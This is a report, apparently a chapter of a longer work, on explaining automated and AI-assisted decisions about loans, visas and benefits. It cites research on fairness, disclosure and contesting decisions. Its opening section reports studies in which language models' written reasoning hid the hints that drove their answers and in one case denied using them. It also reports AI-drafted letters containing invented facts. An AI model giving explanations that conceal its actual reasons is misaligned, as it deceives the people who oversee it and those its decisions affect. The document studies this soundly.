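Some organisations now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess files or write about them. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether they are.

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by asking it the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used hints of this kind, including example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted ones, and the models wrote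 plausible arguments for them. Of 426 explanations for answers that the hints had swayed, only one mentioned the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on newer models that reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model had used a hint but its output stated that the question contained none.

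Other tests remove or change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three that Tamera Lanham and colleagues used in 2023: asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and rewording it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found models often keep writing out reasons long after they have settled on an answer.

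The exact percentages deserve some caution because, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues, they vary with the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges the hint. The 2025 figures also come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and from exam questions, which are very different from casework.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. A model that works out a benefit entitlement over several steps may therefore leave a more reliable record than one that judges whether a claimant's story is believable. The findings are less reassuring when a model can solve the problem without writing out its steps.

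The main lesson for a caseworker is that a factor left out of a model's explanation may still have affected its recommendation. If the model recommends refusing a claim and its explanation covers only missing documents, she cannot rule out an effect from the claimant's nationality or an earlier refusal noted on the first page. Researchers in the experiments knew which cue to look for because they had planted it, but a real file contains hundreds of possible cues.

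An office can partly check the reason a model gives by changing the application. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes this kind of test. If the model's text says that low income was decisive, staff can raise the income in a copy of the application, change nothing else and ask again. If the model still recommends refusal, low income was not decisive. Staff would have to repeat the test several times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. They cannot do this at a counter while people are queuing, but the office could test a sample of cases in advance.

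An explanation requested after the decision is the weakest evidence of all. A model given the file and the outcome will write text connecting them, and it could do much the same for the opposite outcome, so the text is no evidence of why the official decided as she did.

### Letters containing facts that nobody supplied

A letter can also contain invented facts. In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian lawyer, recounts that the refusal letter said her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties it listed included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done and her application did not mention.

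The department stated in a disclaimer on the letter that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision, according to the Toronto Star, as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Her lawyer asked how any human being could have made that decision and requested reconsideration. The department reopened the file.

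This could have happened in at least two ways. The officer may have read a false summary of the application and refused Adé because of it, in which case the letter gave the actual ground for the refusal, but that ground was false. Or the officer may have refused her for some other reason and the software added the duties while drafting the letter, in which case they were an invented reason. Finding out would require the officer's notes and the time-stamped output. The disclaimer does not settle the question, because a summary can determine the outcome without recommending one.

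The department told New Canadian Media, for its article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. That could also be true even if someone else used it at an earlier stage. Immigration lawyers interviewed for the article said that applicants' records contain no simple note of whether automated sorting was used in their case. One lawyer cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary visa application. Adé applied for permanent residence, so the figure may not apply to her, but it gives some idea of how little checking "verified by an officer" might involve.

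In Britain, the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, relying on a policy note dated July 2021 that supposedly showed Morocco could protect her. The Law Platform, summarising a report in The Guardian, says that a judge found no trace of the note and concluded that it had apparently never existed. The Home Office then produced a different, unpublished document, which did not say Morocco was generally safe for women in her position. The judge thought the refusal letter had features typical of AI-generated text but did not establish that anyone had used AI. Her appeal was still pending in July 2026.

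A recent Canadian case is a reason not to assume that every invented citation comes from AI. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that a tribunal member quoted a nonexistent Federal Court ruling as saying that criminal harassment is consistently treated as a serious crime. The tribunal directs its members not to use AI, and the refugee's own lawyer attributed the mistake to carelessness. Judge Angus Grant sent the case back. He said he would not have minded much if the member had forgotten a citation or accurately paraphrased real rulings, but the invented quotation answered the question the tribunal had to decide. For letters that software helped to write, it also seems sensible to treat an error as most serious when the decision depends on it.

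The most likely route for such errors is probably the summary an official reads before deciding. Since April 2026, all Home Office asylum caseworkers have had a tool that summarises interviews using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that in the pilot, the Home Office removed 9 percent of summaries as too inaccurate or incomplete. Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 0.3 percent of the tool's summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries they checked, about 22 percent, failed. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its figures come from ministers' answers and official documents. They do not show how serious the failures were or how many changed a decision.

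Illingworth adds that claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. A caseworker who relies on the summary could sincerely write that a claimant contradicted herself when she did not. The letter would accurately report the caseworker's reason, even though that reason rested on a mistake about the claimant. The only safeguard within the caseworker's control is to check each fact against the interview record before putting it in the letter, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

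Software can correct the spelling in a police report on the use of force, but however accurate it becomes, it has no access to what the officer was thinking. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago noted that a body camera had recorded an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief description and some pictures. Ian Adams, a criminologist, told Fortune (2025) that courts need the specific officer's thoughts at that moment to judge whether force was justified, and that asking a chatbot to supply them amounts to begging it to make up facts.

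### What a worker may claim from each output

Using the refused loan as an example, a worker could go this far with each kind of output:

| What the worker has | What she can say | What it does not tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Printed rule and figures | "You scored −10 and needed 0. Here is the calculation." | Why the lender chose those weights, or what a later reviewer thought |
| Reason codes for the lender's decision | "The bank lists missed payments and income as its main reasons." | How much each counted, or which change would have been enough |
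| Factor scores | "Compared with the average applicant, your income cost you the most points." | Whether income would still come first in another comparison |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With everything else the same, an income of 35,000 would have passed that day." | Whether low income was the main reason, or whether the next application will succeed |
| Language model text | "Software drafted this explanation. I have checked these facts against your file." | Whether the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the decision |

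If the adviser does not know which comparison produced the factor scores, she can still tell the customer that the bank's software ranked income first and that she does not know what it compared him with. The person who set up the software will know, and she can know too if the bank prints the comparison next to the scores.

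## Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer

A customer who is refused a loan may see the refusal differently if he is told that the bank's software ranked his income as the most important factor. In most experiments, people rate a refusal with reasons as fairer than the same refusal without them, whether a person or a program decided. Even reasons that tell them nothing raise their ratings somewhat. The main experiments on AI decisions did not compare true reasons with false ones, so a high fairness rating is poor evidence that a worker has told the truth.

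### Why people who lose care about procedure

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on mock legal disputes in the 1970s. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, such as choosing which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Participants tended to see a procedure as fairer if the two sides could present their own cases, even if they then lost. Thibaut and Walker explained this largely by self-interest, arguing that people want to control the process because it gives them a better chance of a good result. A loan applicant who can only fill in the fields on a form has very little control over the process.

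E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that self-interest only partly explains why people care about fair procedures. People also want a voice and respectful treatment, because these show them that the authority takes them seriously. In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this with 179 students who had to meet a target in a work task. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some could do so only afterwards, and some could not comment. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated it fairer than those who could not comment did.

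Tyler also studied people's real dealings with the police and courts. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see those authorities as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate reported breaking the law less often.

Researchers now usually divide perceived fairness into four parts. Distributive fairness concerns whether the outcome was deserved, procedural fairness how the decision was made, interpersonal fairness whether people were treated with respect, and informational fairness whether the explanation was adequate. People who rate a decision highly on one part tend to rate it highly on the others. In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, a study of automated decisions, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.69 between thinking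 a process fair and thinking its outcome deserved. They compare this with a correlation of 0.48 in a 2001 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies of decisions in organisations. A correlation cannot show which judgement came first, but it gives some reason to expect that a better explanation will make a refusal easier to accept.

In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 samples, John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt found that explanations made decisions seem fairer and made people more cooperative and less inclined to retaliate. Explanations helped most after bad news. Excuses, in which the decision-maker says that circumstances left her no choice, worked better than justifications, in which she accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right.

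The excuse "The computer won't let me" is true for front-desk staff who must refuse anyone with a red light. One German loan adviser found inflation a convenient excuse for a new income threshold because customers could not check it. Workers can therefore gain by blaming something outside their control, whether or not it affected the decision.

### A refusal that cites only "applicable regulations"

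In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how detailed a reason must be before it affects how fair a decision seems. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read refusals of an asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology.

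The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of letter:

- no reason at all
- an empty reason, saying only that the decision was based on the applicable regulations
- the general rule, such as the grades and previous degree the university requires
- the rule and a causal reason, for example that the graduate had only 8 credits in biological psychology, which was too few
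- the rule and a counterfactual explanation, for example that 10 credits would have got her in

Half the participants read letters signed by an official, and the other half read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the person.

The causal and counterfactual letters did not differ significantly overall, so the table combines them. Each figure is the average of the two ratings across all three cases.

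| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Program decided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Rule and a reason about the person's own case | 4.01 | 3.82 | 0.19 |

Even the best letters scored only around 4, the middle of the scale. When an official had decided, the empty reason raised the rating by about 0.4 points, about half as much as a specific reason did. When a program had decided, it raised the rating by about 0.3 points, about a quarter as much as a specific reason did. In the university case, an official's empty reason did as well as the specific ones and better than the general rule, possibly because the rule was long and hard to follow.

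Henning and Langenbach conclude that public agencies can already gain something by giving very limited reasons, which are easy to automate. Any gain is in how the agency looks. Every lawful decision follows the applicable regulations, so that sentence is about as informative as "you did not meet the criteria". The asylum seeker could not have learned from it that only spouses and minor children count as family.

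Participants did respond to the content of a reason, though. A reason about the person's own case scored about 0.4 points higher than the empty one when an official made the decision, and about 0.9 points higher when a program did. A public body that uses automated decisions therefore has more to gain from giving specific reasons than one where people decide.

### What more detail changes

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) trained a program on past home-loan decisions and showed participants some of the applications it had refused. One group received no explanation. A second saw the factors the program used and the applicant's details. A third also saw a ranking of the factors, and a fourth saw all of this plus three changes that would each have led to approval.

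On a five-point scale, ratings of informational fairness rose from 2.71 with no explanation to 2.93, 3.30 and 3.68 as people received more information. Ratings of how trustworthy the decision process was rose from 3.01 to 3.51. The list of factors alone made no significant difference to either rating, but fewer people who received it said they needed more information to judge whether the process was fair. The share who said so was 79 percent with no explanation, just under half with the list, and 22 percent with all the information. The researchers counted people who left the question blank as satisfied, so these figures probably understate how many people wanted more information.

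A detailed explanation also gives people something to object to. The list showed that the program used gender, although gender ranked last. One participant in the best-informed group thought this was unfair and wanted to know how much gender had counted. A lender that left gender out of its explanation might well have received a higher rating, but the explanation would have been less honest.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan a bank had refused. Only some participants saw an explanation. The researchers also varied whether a bank employee checked the cases the program was unsure about, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

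The explanation made participants feel that Kim had received adequate information. But it seemed to improve only one of seven ratings of the procedure, whether the bank treated everyone consistently, and not others such as accuracy and lack of bias. A right to contest the refusal did improve ratings of the procedure, and these predicted overall fairness ratings much better than ratings of the information did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). So an adviser who can't explain a refusal but knows how to contest it can still tell the customer something that matters to her.

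Participants rated Kim's chance to express views higher when Kim had a right to contest the decision, but the ratings were still negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the rating was −1.84 with no right to contest, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information, and −0.65 if Kim could ask for a new human reviewer. Kim could object only after the bank had decided without asking for Kim's views.

The type of explanation may matter less than designers of explanation software hope. Binns and colleagues used made-up cases, including refused loans and car insurance prices, and compared four types:

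- a list of factors with their weights
- changes that would have led to a better result
- a similar past customer
- statistics about people in the same groups

Among 260 people who each saw only one type of explanation, the type made little difference to how fair the decision seemed. When 65 other people compared all four types for the same case, they rated the explanation that cited a similar customer lower than the others, especially the one that listed changes that would have helped. One of the 19 interviewees objected that Jing would not necessarily do badly just because Joel, the similar customer, had.

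A bank customer normally sees only one explanation. If it gives her income as the main reason, she doesn't see that an explanation computed from a different reference case might have given her missed payment instead. She may be satisfied with the explanation she got because she has nothing to compare it with.

The political scientist Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen published related experiments in 2023, using the cases of a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He compared giving outsiders access to an algorithm with explaining its decision. Explanation increased trust more, and some of that trust extended to the human official, but the effects differed between the two cases. Public access lets experts check whether an explanation is true. If people care more about receiving an explanation than about whether anyone can check it, public bodies will gain little trust by allowing the checks.

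### Whether a person makes the decision seem fairer

The officials in Henning and Langenbach's letters scored higher than the program with every kind of reason, but people don't always rate human decision-makers higher. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl's *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, a second study of loan refusals, gave participants identical explanations but told half of them that a company representative had decided and the other half that an automated system had. In 196 responses, the automated system scored 3.68 for informational fairness and the human 3.47. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly.

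The participants in the second study were 26 years old on average, and the preference for automation came mainly from those who knew more about AI. They were also judging a company's loan decision rather than a public authority's decision about a child or an asylum seeker. They rated the information they were given, not the fairness of the outcome. Any of these differences could explain why the studies found opposite results.

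What the person does also seems to matter. In the experiment about Kim, having an employee check only the uncertain cases didn't measurably change ratings of the procedure. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave the person a larger role. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, then asked 223 others about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the program decided by itself to send the owner a warning. In the other, it flagged the address, and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided.

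Participants thought that the civil servant working with the program was more capable, more caring and more principled than the program alone. Those who rated ability and principle higher also tended to rate the process as fairer. But participants still gave the civil servant a negative rating for caring about owners' interests, −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the program alone.

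These results give organisations a reason to say that a person made the decision. In a German bank, that is true when an analyst has examined a yellow light, but not when front-desk staff have to follow a red one. Participants knew only what the researchers told them about the procedure, and bank customers usually depend on the bank in much the same way. Telling customers "A colleague looked at your application" might therefore improve their opinion of a refusal even if nobody had looked.

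### What admitting to AI costs

Workers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit using AI, and there is some evidence for this. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports that this happened in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. The tasks included writing messages, analysis and art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, professors and analysts.

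Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust regardless of how the disclosure was worded, whether it was compulsory, or whether people already knew about the AI use. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. They attribute the loss to a lack of legitimacy, because people see using AI as a departure from the proper way to do the work.

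But staying silent is risky too. According to a University of Arizona summary of the research, people lose even more trust in someone whose AI use comes to light later. Whether this favors disclosure depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by one point and later exposure lowers it by two. Silence then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one half. A refused customer is unlikely to discover how a letter was written, so workers need a better reason to be candid than keeping the customer's trust.

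The people in these experiments had used AI for work that others might expect them to do themselves, much like a caseworker who lets a language model draft her reasons. A bank adviser who explains that the bank uses a lending program is in a different position, because customers may never have thought that the adviser decided alone. Henning and Langenbach's results are a more direct guide to official decisions. Letters that disclosed full automation scored 0.56 points lower than letters from an official when neither included a reason, but only 0.19 points lower when both included a specific one.

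Disclosure may also have benefits that trust ratings don't measure. In an experiment with news readers, a detailed notice about AI lowered trust in an article, but a one-line notice did not. Both kinds of notice led readers to check the sources more often. AI-written letters can contain invented facts, so recipients could benefit from trusting them a little less and checking them more.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) observed investment decisions rather than relying on questionnaires alone. They worked with a large German savings bank to recruit customers visiting two of its branches in autumn 2021. Each customer looked at ten personal loans, with 100 euros to invest in each, and made every decision twice, before and after receiving advice. At least one customer in ten would have one of these decisions paid out for real.

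The researchers randomly told customers that their advice came from AI, from a banker working with AI, or from a banker alone. The last two groups received the same advice, which bankers had produced with AI's help, but the last group was not told about the AI. In the analysis of 130 customers, those who knew that a banker had worked with AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those advised by AI alone. Telling customers about the AI's role, rather than hiding it, made no significant difference.

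The bankers did not significantly change the accuracy of the AI's recommendations. Yang and colleagues, who also ran an online experiment, conclude that customers were emotionally reassured by a human's involvement, rather than convinced that the advice was better. A bank could therefore benefit from involving its staff even if they don't improve the advice.

The experiment offers encouraging but limited evidence about candour. It had just over 40 customers in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust from disclosure. It also measured whether customers followed advice, not whether they thought it fair, and the bank had not refused them anything. The researchers described the advisers differently too, for example by telling customers how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker was.

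### Whether ratings can tell a true reason from an invented one

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported the best-known experiment on empty reasons. They asked 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university to let someone else go first. When that person had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said only that she had to make copies, which explained nothing.

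When the request was for twenty pages, only 24 percent agreed after hearing the empty reason, the same as with no reason, compared with 42 percent when she said she was in a rush. Langer's team concluded that people often respond to the form of a reason without thinking about it, unless the request is enough trouble to make them think.

Each of the five-page groups had only about 15 people, and later results were more mixed. Valerie Folkes partly repeated the experiment in 1985 and found that the content of the reason did matter. People were less willing to give way to someone who just did not want to wait than to someone whose reason was outside her control. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations with 30 users of a program that recommended meals. Users trusted the program about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one, although 30 people are too few to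 show that the level of trust was equal.

If people think harder when more depends on the answer, empty reasons should fail for a refused loan or a lost daycare place. Henning and Langenbach's empty reason still worked for decisions that serious, but their participants had nothing at stake. Their results and Folkes's both suggest that people notice whether a reason has content, but neither shows that people notice whether the content is true.

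The questionnaires cannot show this either. Binns and colleagues describe informational fairness as whether explanations are candid, thorough and tailored to the person. Schoeffer and colleagues asked whether the information was thorough, reasonable, tailored and helpful for understanding and judging the process, and Yurrita and colleagues asked similar questions in the study about Kim. Neither questionnaire asked about candour, which participants could only have guessed at. Binns and colleagues said they were not testing whether explanations matched the program's real logic, and acknowledged the risk that explanations become "comforting stories".

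An invented reason can easily score well on these questions. "There is a problem in your credit history" is specific, short, easy to understand and about the customer's own case. An adviser who says, "The program lists an unstable financial situation, and I don't know why" is telling the truth but would probably score lower for thoroughness and understanding. The experiments didn't compare these two answers, so they don't show how much lower the honest one would score. But a bank that judged its advisers by customer ratings would probably encourage them to make things up, just as passenger ratings gave the South Korean drivers a motive to offer some explanation for every detour.

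The people whose fairness ratings rise most after an explanation may also be the least able to judge it. In the study about Kim, explanations seemed to raise ratings of informational fairness most among participants who knew little about AI. This finding came from an unplanned analysis and needs confirmation. These participants may have had more to learn, or they may have been easier to satisfy. A better test would give people explanations of decisions that contain mistakes and check whether they notice. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), did this in an experiment.

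### When the refusal is real

Nearly all these ratings came from people reading about someone else. Researchers often choose this design because people's judgements of fairness depend heavily on whether the decision went their way. In 2020 Ruotong Wang and colleagues asked online workers about an algorithm for awarding a qualification on their platform. Participants rated it as fairer when it favoured them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was very biased against particular groups. Reading about someone else removes the influence of the outcome, which makes the effect of an explanation easier to see but probably makes explanations look more important than they are to a customer who has been refused.

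Henning and Langenbach's data contain a hint of how a personal stake affects ratings. Parents rated the daycare refusals about 0.15 points lower than people without children did. A causal reason raised ratings of the same refusals by about 1.5 points, a much larger effect. But parents reading about a stranger's child have lost nothing, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a mother would feel if she had to give up work. Yurrita and colleagues found no difference in ratings of the procedure between a home loan and a holiday loan, although participants agreed that the home loan mattered more. In both cases, participants were judging a decision about an applicant called Kim, not about themselves.

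Some evidence from people with real losses supports the findings from the scenarios. In 1990 Jerald Greenberg reported on a manufacturer that had cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the cut at length and expressed regret, while those at the other said little. Employee theft rose at both plants, but much more at the second. This is stronger evidence than a rating because it measures what people did. But Greenberg compared only one plant of each kind, and he could not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the regret.

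So a good explanation will probably help real customers and claimants too, though it's uncertain how much. A false explanation may work differently on real applicants, because they know things about themselves that someone reading a scenario in a study doesn't. Kémy Adé knew she had never built robot panels. The German bank customer knew he had no outstanding debts, although he gave up when the adviser insisted. An adviser therefore takes a much bigger risk by inventing a fact about the customer than by inventing a new income threshold, because the customer doesn't know what the old threshold was.

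## Whether explanations help people find errors and contest decisions

An explanation can make a refused customer feel able to challenge the decision without making her any better at challenging it. Studies that only measure how people feel cannot detect this. The FCA's researchers measured people's confidence and also gave them a task with right and wrong answers. The explanations that made people more confident made them worse at the task.

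### Five credit decisions, three of them wrong

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 British adults online and showed them five fictional credit applications. For each one, participants saw the applicant's details, the lender's decision and an explanation. They then imagined they were the applicant and either accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the lender's program could make mistakes, and paid them for correct answers.

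The program was a decision tree that the researchers had built from the FCA's credit records to predict who would miss a payment in the next year. One of the five decisions was a correct approval and one was a correct refusal. The other three were wrong refusals, each with a different cause:

- The program's data included a debt collection account against the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed none.
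- The program looked only at recent debt collection accounts. It ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using just 11 percent of the available credit.
- The program failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Participants could find the false debt collection account by comparing the explanation with the profile. To find the other two mistakes, they had to judge whether the program's way of deciding made sense, because there was nothing to look up.

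Each participant saw only one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the program, including items it had not used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second, a factor ranking, covered only the items the program had used and showed how important each one was and whether it made approval more or less likely. The third, a combined explanation, added the sources and averages to this ranking. The fourth added the program's exact rule to the combined explanation, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

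The table shows what share of the data-list group judged each decision correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Decision | Data list | Factor ranking | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
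| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Of the people who saw the data list, 94 percent accepted the correct refusal, so they were not simply challenging every refusal. Yet they were the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, at 72 percent, which was 4 to 6 points lower than the other groups. They were also the least likely to think they had enough information (62 percent). People who saw the rule were the most likely to think so (78 percent), even though they made the most mistakes.

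The extra detail taught people how the program weighed the facts, but it didn't help them see when the weighing was wrong. When asked which factor mattered most, 67 percent of the data-list group answered correctly, and the other groups did 16 to 18 percentage points better.

### Why more detail might hide a mistake

The researchers did not expect these results, according to the FCA's web summary of *Credit where credit is due*. They offer two hypotheses. One is that mistakes are harder to spot among more information. The data list contained more items than the factor ranking, which could explain why people who saw the ranking were slightly better at noticing the false debt collection account. An earlier experiment, published by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, also found that people who saw more information were worse at detecting a model's mistakes. If this hypothesis is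 right, the ranking would lose its advantage when the program uses many factors.

The other hypothesis is that people think their job is to check whether the program followed its rule. Someone who reads that the program refuses anyone with a recent debt collection account, and sees that the applicant has one, may stop there without asking whether it is sensible to refuse someone on £180,000 a year for that reason alone. The strongest evidence for this is the comparison between the two combined explanations, which were identical except for the rule. Adding the rule cut the share of people who challenged that refusal from 71 to 59 percent. The experiment shows fairly clearly that the rule caused the drop, but it was not designed to show why.

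Some participants who saw the rule may also have had a different idea of what counts as a mistake. Belton and colleagues called a refusal wrong if it did not match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment, though they acknowledge that real lenders have other criteria too. These participants may have thought that the rule was harsh but that a lender was entitled to apply it, and the researchers would have marked their answers as incorrect.

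The data-list group may have been right without knowing why, since nobody had told them which items the program used. They could see an income of £280,000 beside the average for past applicants and conclude that something had gone wrong, which is enough to start a challenge but probably not to win it.

The experiment has other limits. Every participant received some explanation, so it cannot show that a data list is better than nothing. It covered only one simplified program and three mistakes. Three of the five decisions were wrong, presumably a much higher rate than real customers face, and a bank is unlikely to warn customers that its program makes errors. Participants also only had to answer on a screen to challenge a decision.

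Consumer organisations and lawyers can't dispute a lender's rules without seeing them, so lenders should not keep them secret. But an adviser could first go through the customer's data with her and ask whether anything is false or missing, then explain how the program used it. The researchers did not test this order, but it would ask the customer to use her own judgement before she sees the program's logic.

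All four explanations in the experiment were also true. Over 90 percent of people caught the false debt collection account because the explanation showed them the entry the program had actually used. If an adviser had instead told them that the bank had raised its income threshold, they would have had nothing to check against the profile.

### What people wanted to know before they objected

The FCA's participants chose whether to accept or challenge a decision. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people what they would need to make a challenge. All had rented out their homes to holidaymakers in cities that try to detect illegal rentals. The case was a program that Amsterdam had planned but had not put into use by January 2024. When someone reported an address, the program would estimate the probability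 that the owner was letting it illegally, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate.

The researchers showed each person a fictional letter from their own city. In it, the city said that it had found their home to be illegally rented, that this was a first warning, and that it could fine them up to 21,750 euros. It gave them six weeks to object by phone. The interviewees then read an information sheet about the program that included factor scores, the largest of which were for the street code (+3.87) and for whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

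Everyone first wanted to know why the program had picked them out, and the factor scores did not tell them in a form they could use. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one interviewee said. An owner who had never let her home illegally could do nothing about a factor such as her street code. The scores might have accurately explained why the program flagged the address, but the city was accusing the owner of breaking a rule, and she wanted to know which rule and on what evidence.

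Interviewees would accept the warning if they had broken the rules and the city showed them good reasons and evidence. If they had rented out the home with a licence, they would mainly need to clear up the misunderstanding. An owner who had never rented out the home would be in the hardest position, because it is difficult to prove that something did not happen. Some interviewees wanted to question the program itself, but only in that situation.

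Interviewees also wanted different information depending on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little generally did not want to know how the program worked, because they were unsure how they would use the information. Those with some technical knowledge wanted to know about the data, so that they could ask about bias and privacy. Those who had worked on fairness in AI were ready to dispute the weights and how the city had developed the program. An office that sends everyone the same technical sheet will therefore help only a few of them. One interviewee suggested putting a simple diagram of the person's own case first and the details at the end.

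Many interviewees also wanted help from other people. They preferred a human reviewer to an automated one, and many asked for an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology. Several thought it would be more feasible to dispute the program as a group. One said they would not immediately try to discredit the AI if nobody else they knew had received a letter. Another wanted the city to discuss the suspicion with people before issuing a warning, which would let an official catch some mistakes before the owner had to.

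The participants were imagining a letter, so the interviews can't show which information would have helped anyone contest a decision successfully. A third of them knew a lot about AI, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and posters at their own institution. But people with very different levels of knowledge had the same first question, which makes it more likely that others would ask it too.

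### Matching the facts to the challenge

The FCA experiment and the interviews both suggest that a fact useful for one kind of challenge can be useless for another. Someone who says her data are wrong needs different information from someone who says the program treats women worse than men.

| What the person wants to argue | What she needs to know | What she could then bring |
|---|---|---|
| The data about me are wrong | The exact entry the program used, and its source | A document with the correct information |
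| The rule is wrong | The rule, how much it counted, and the policy or law behind it | Evidence that the rule works badly or breaks the law, often with expert help |
| My circumstances are unusual | What the program left out, and who can make an exception | Proof of the circumstance |
| The decision was discriminatory | Which data the program used, and how it treated other people | Comparisons between groups |
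| The wrong person or program decided | Who decided, and what part the program played | The law or contract that promised a human decision |

Frontline workers are often well placed to help with wrong data, since they may have entered some of it themselves. They can also help with unusual circumstances. The man whose severance payment had no place on the bank's form needed someone to tell him that the program had counted him as having no income and that a colleague could process his application by hand. He did not need to know the program's formula, and a counterfactual explanation would have been of little use because he could not have raised his income until his pension started.

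A rule is harder for one person to dispute alone. In the FCA experiment, the people who saw the exact rule were the least likely to challenge the two refusals in which the program weighed the facts badly, so showing a customer the rule may not be enough. She may be more likely to question it if someone also explains its purpose. If a lender refuses people with recent debt collection accounts because such borrowers often miss payments, an applicant with a very high income can argue that the reason doesn't apply to her.

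Discrimination is the hardest of these to see from a single case. An explanation of one woman's refusal may be accurate and still not show that the lender would have approved a man with the same figures. She would need to see the program's output for the same application with only the sex changed, or results for many applicants. Even then, the program might be using something correlated with sex, such as a history of part-time work. The interviewees' idea of a group makes most sense here, because several people who compare their letters may notice a pattern that none of them could have found in her own.

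### How many people appeal, and how many win

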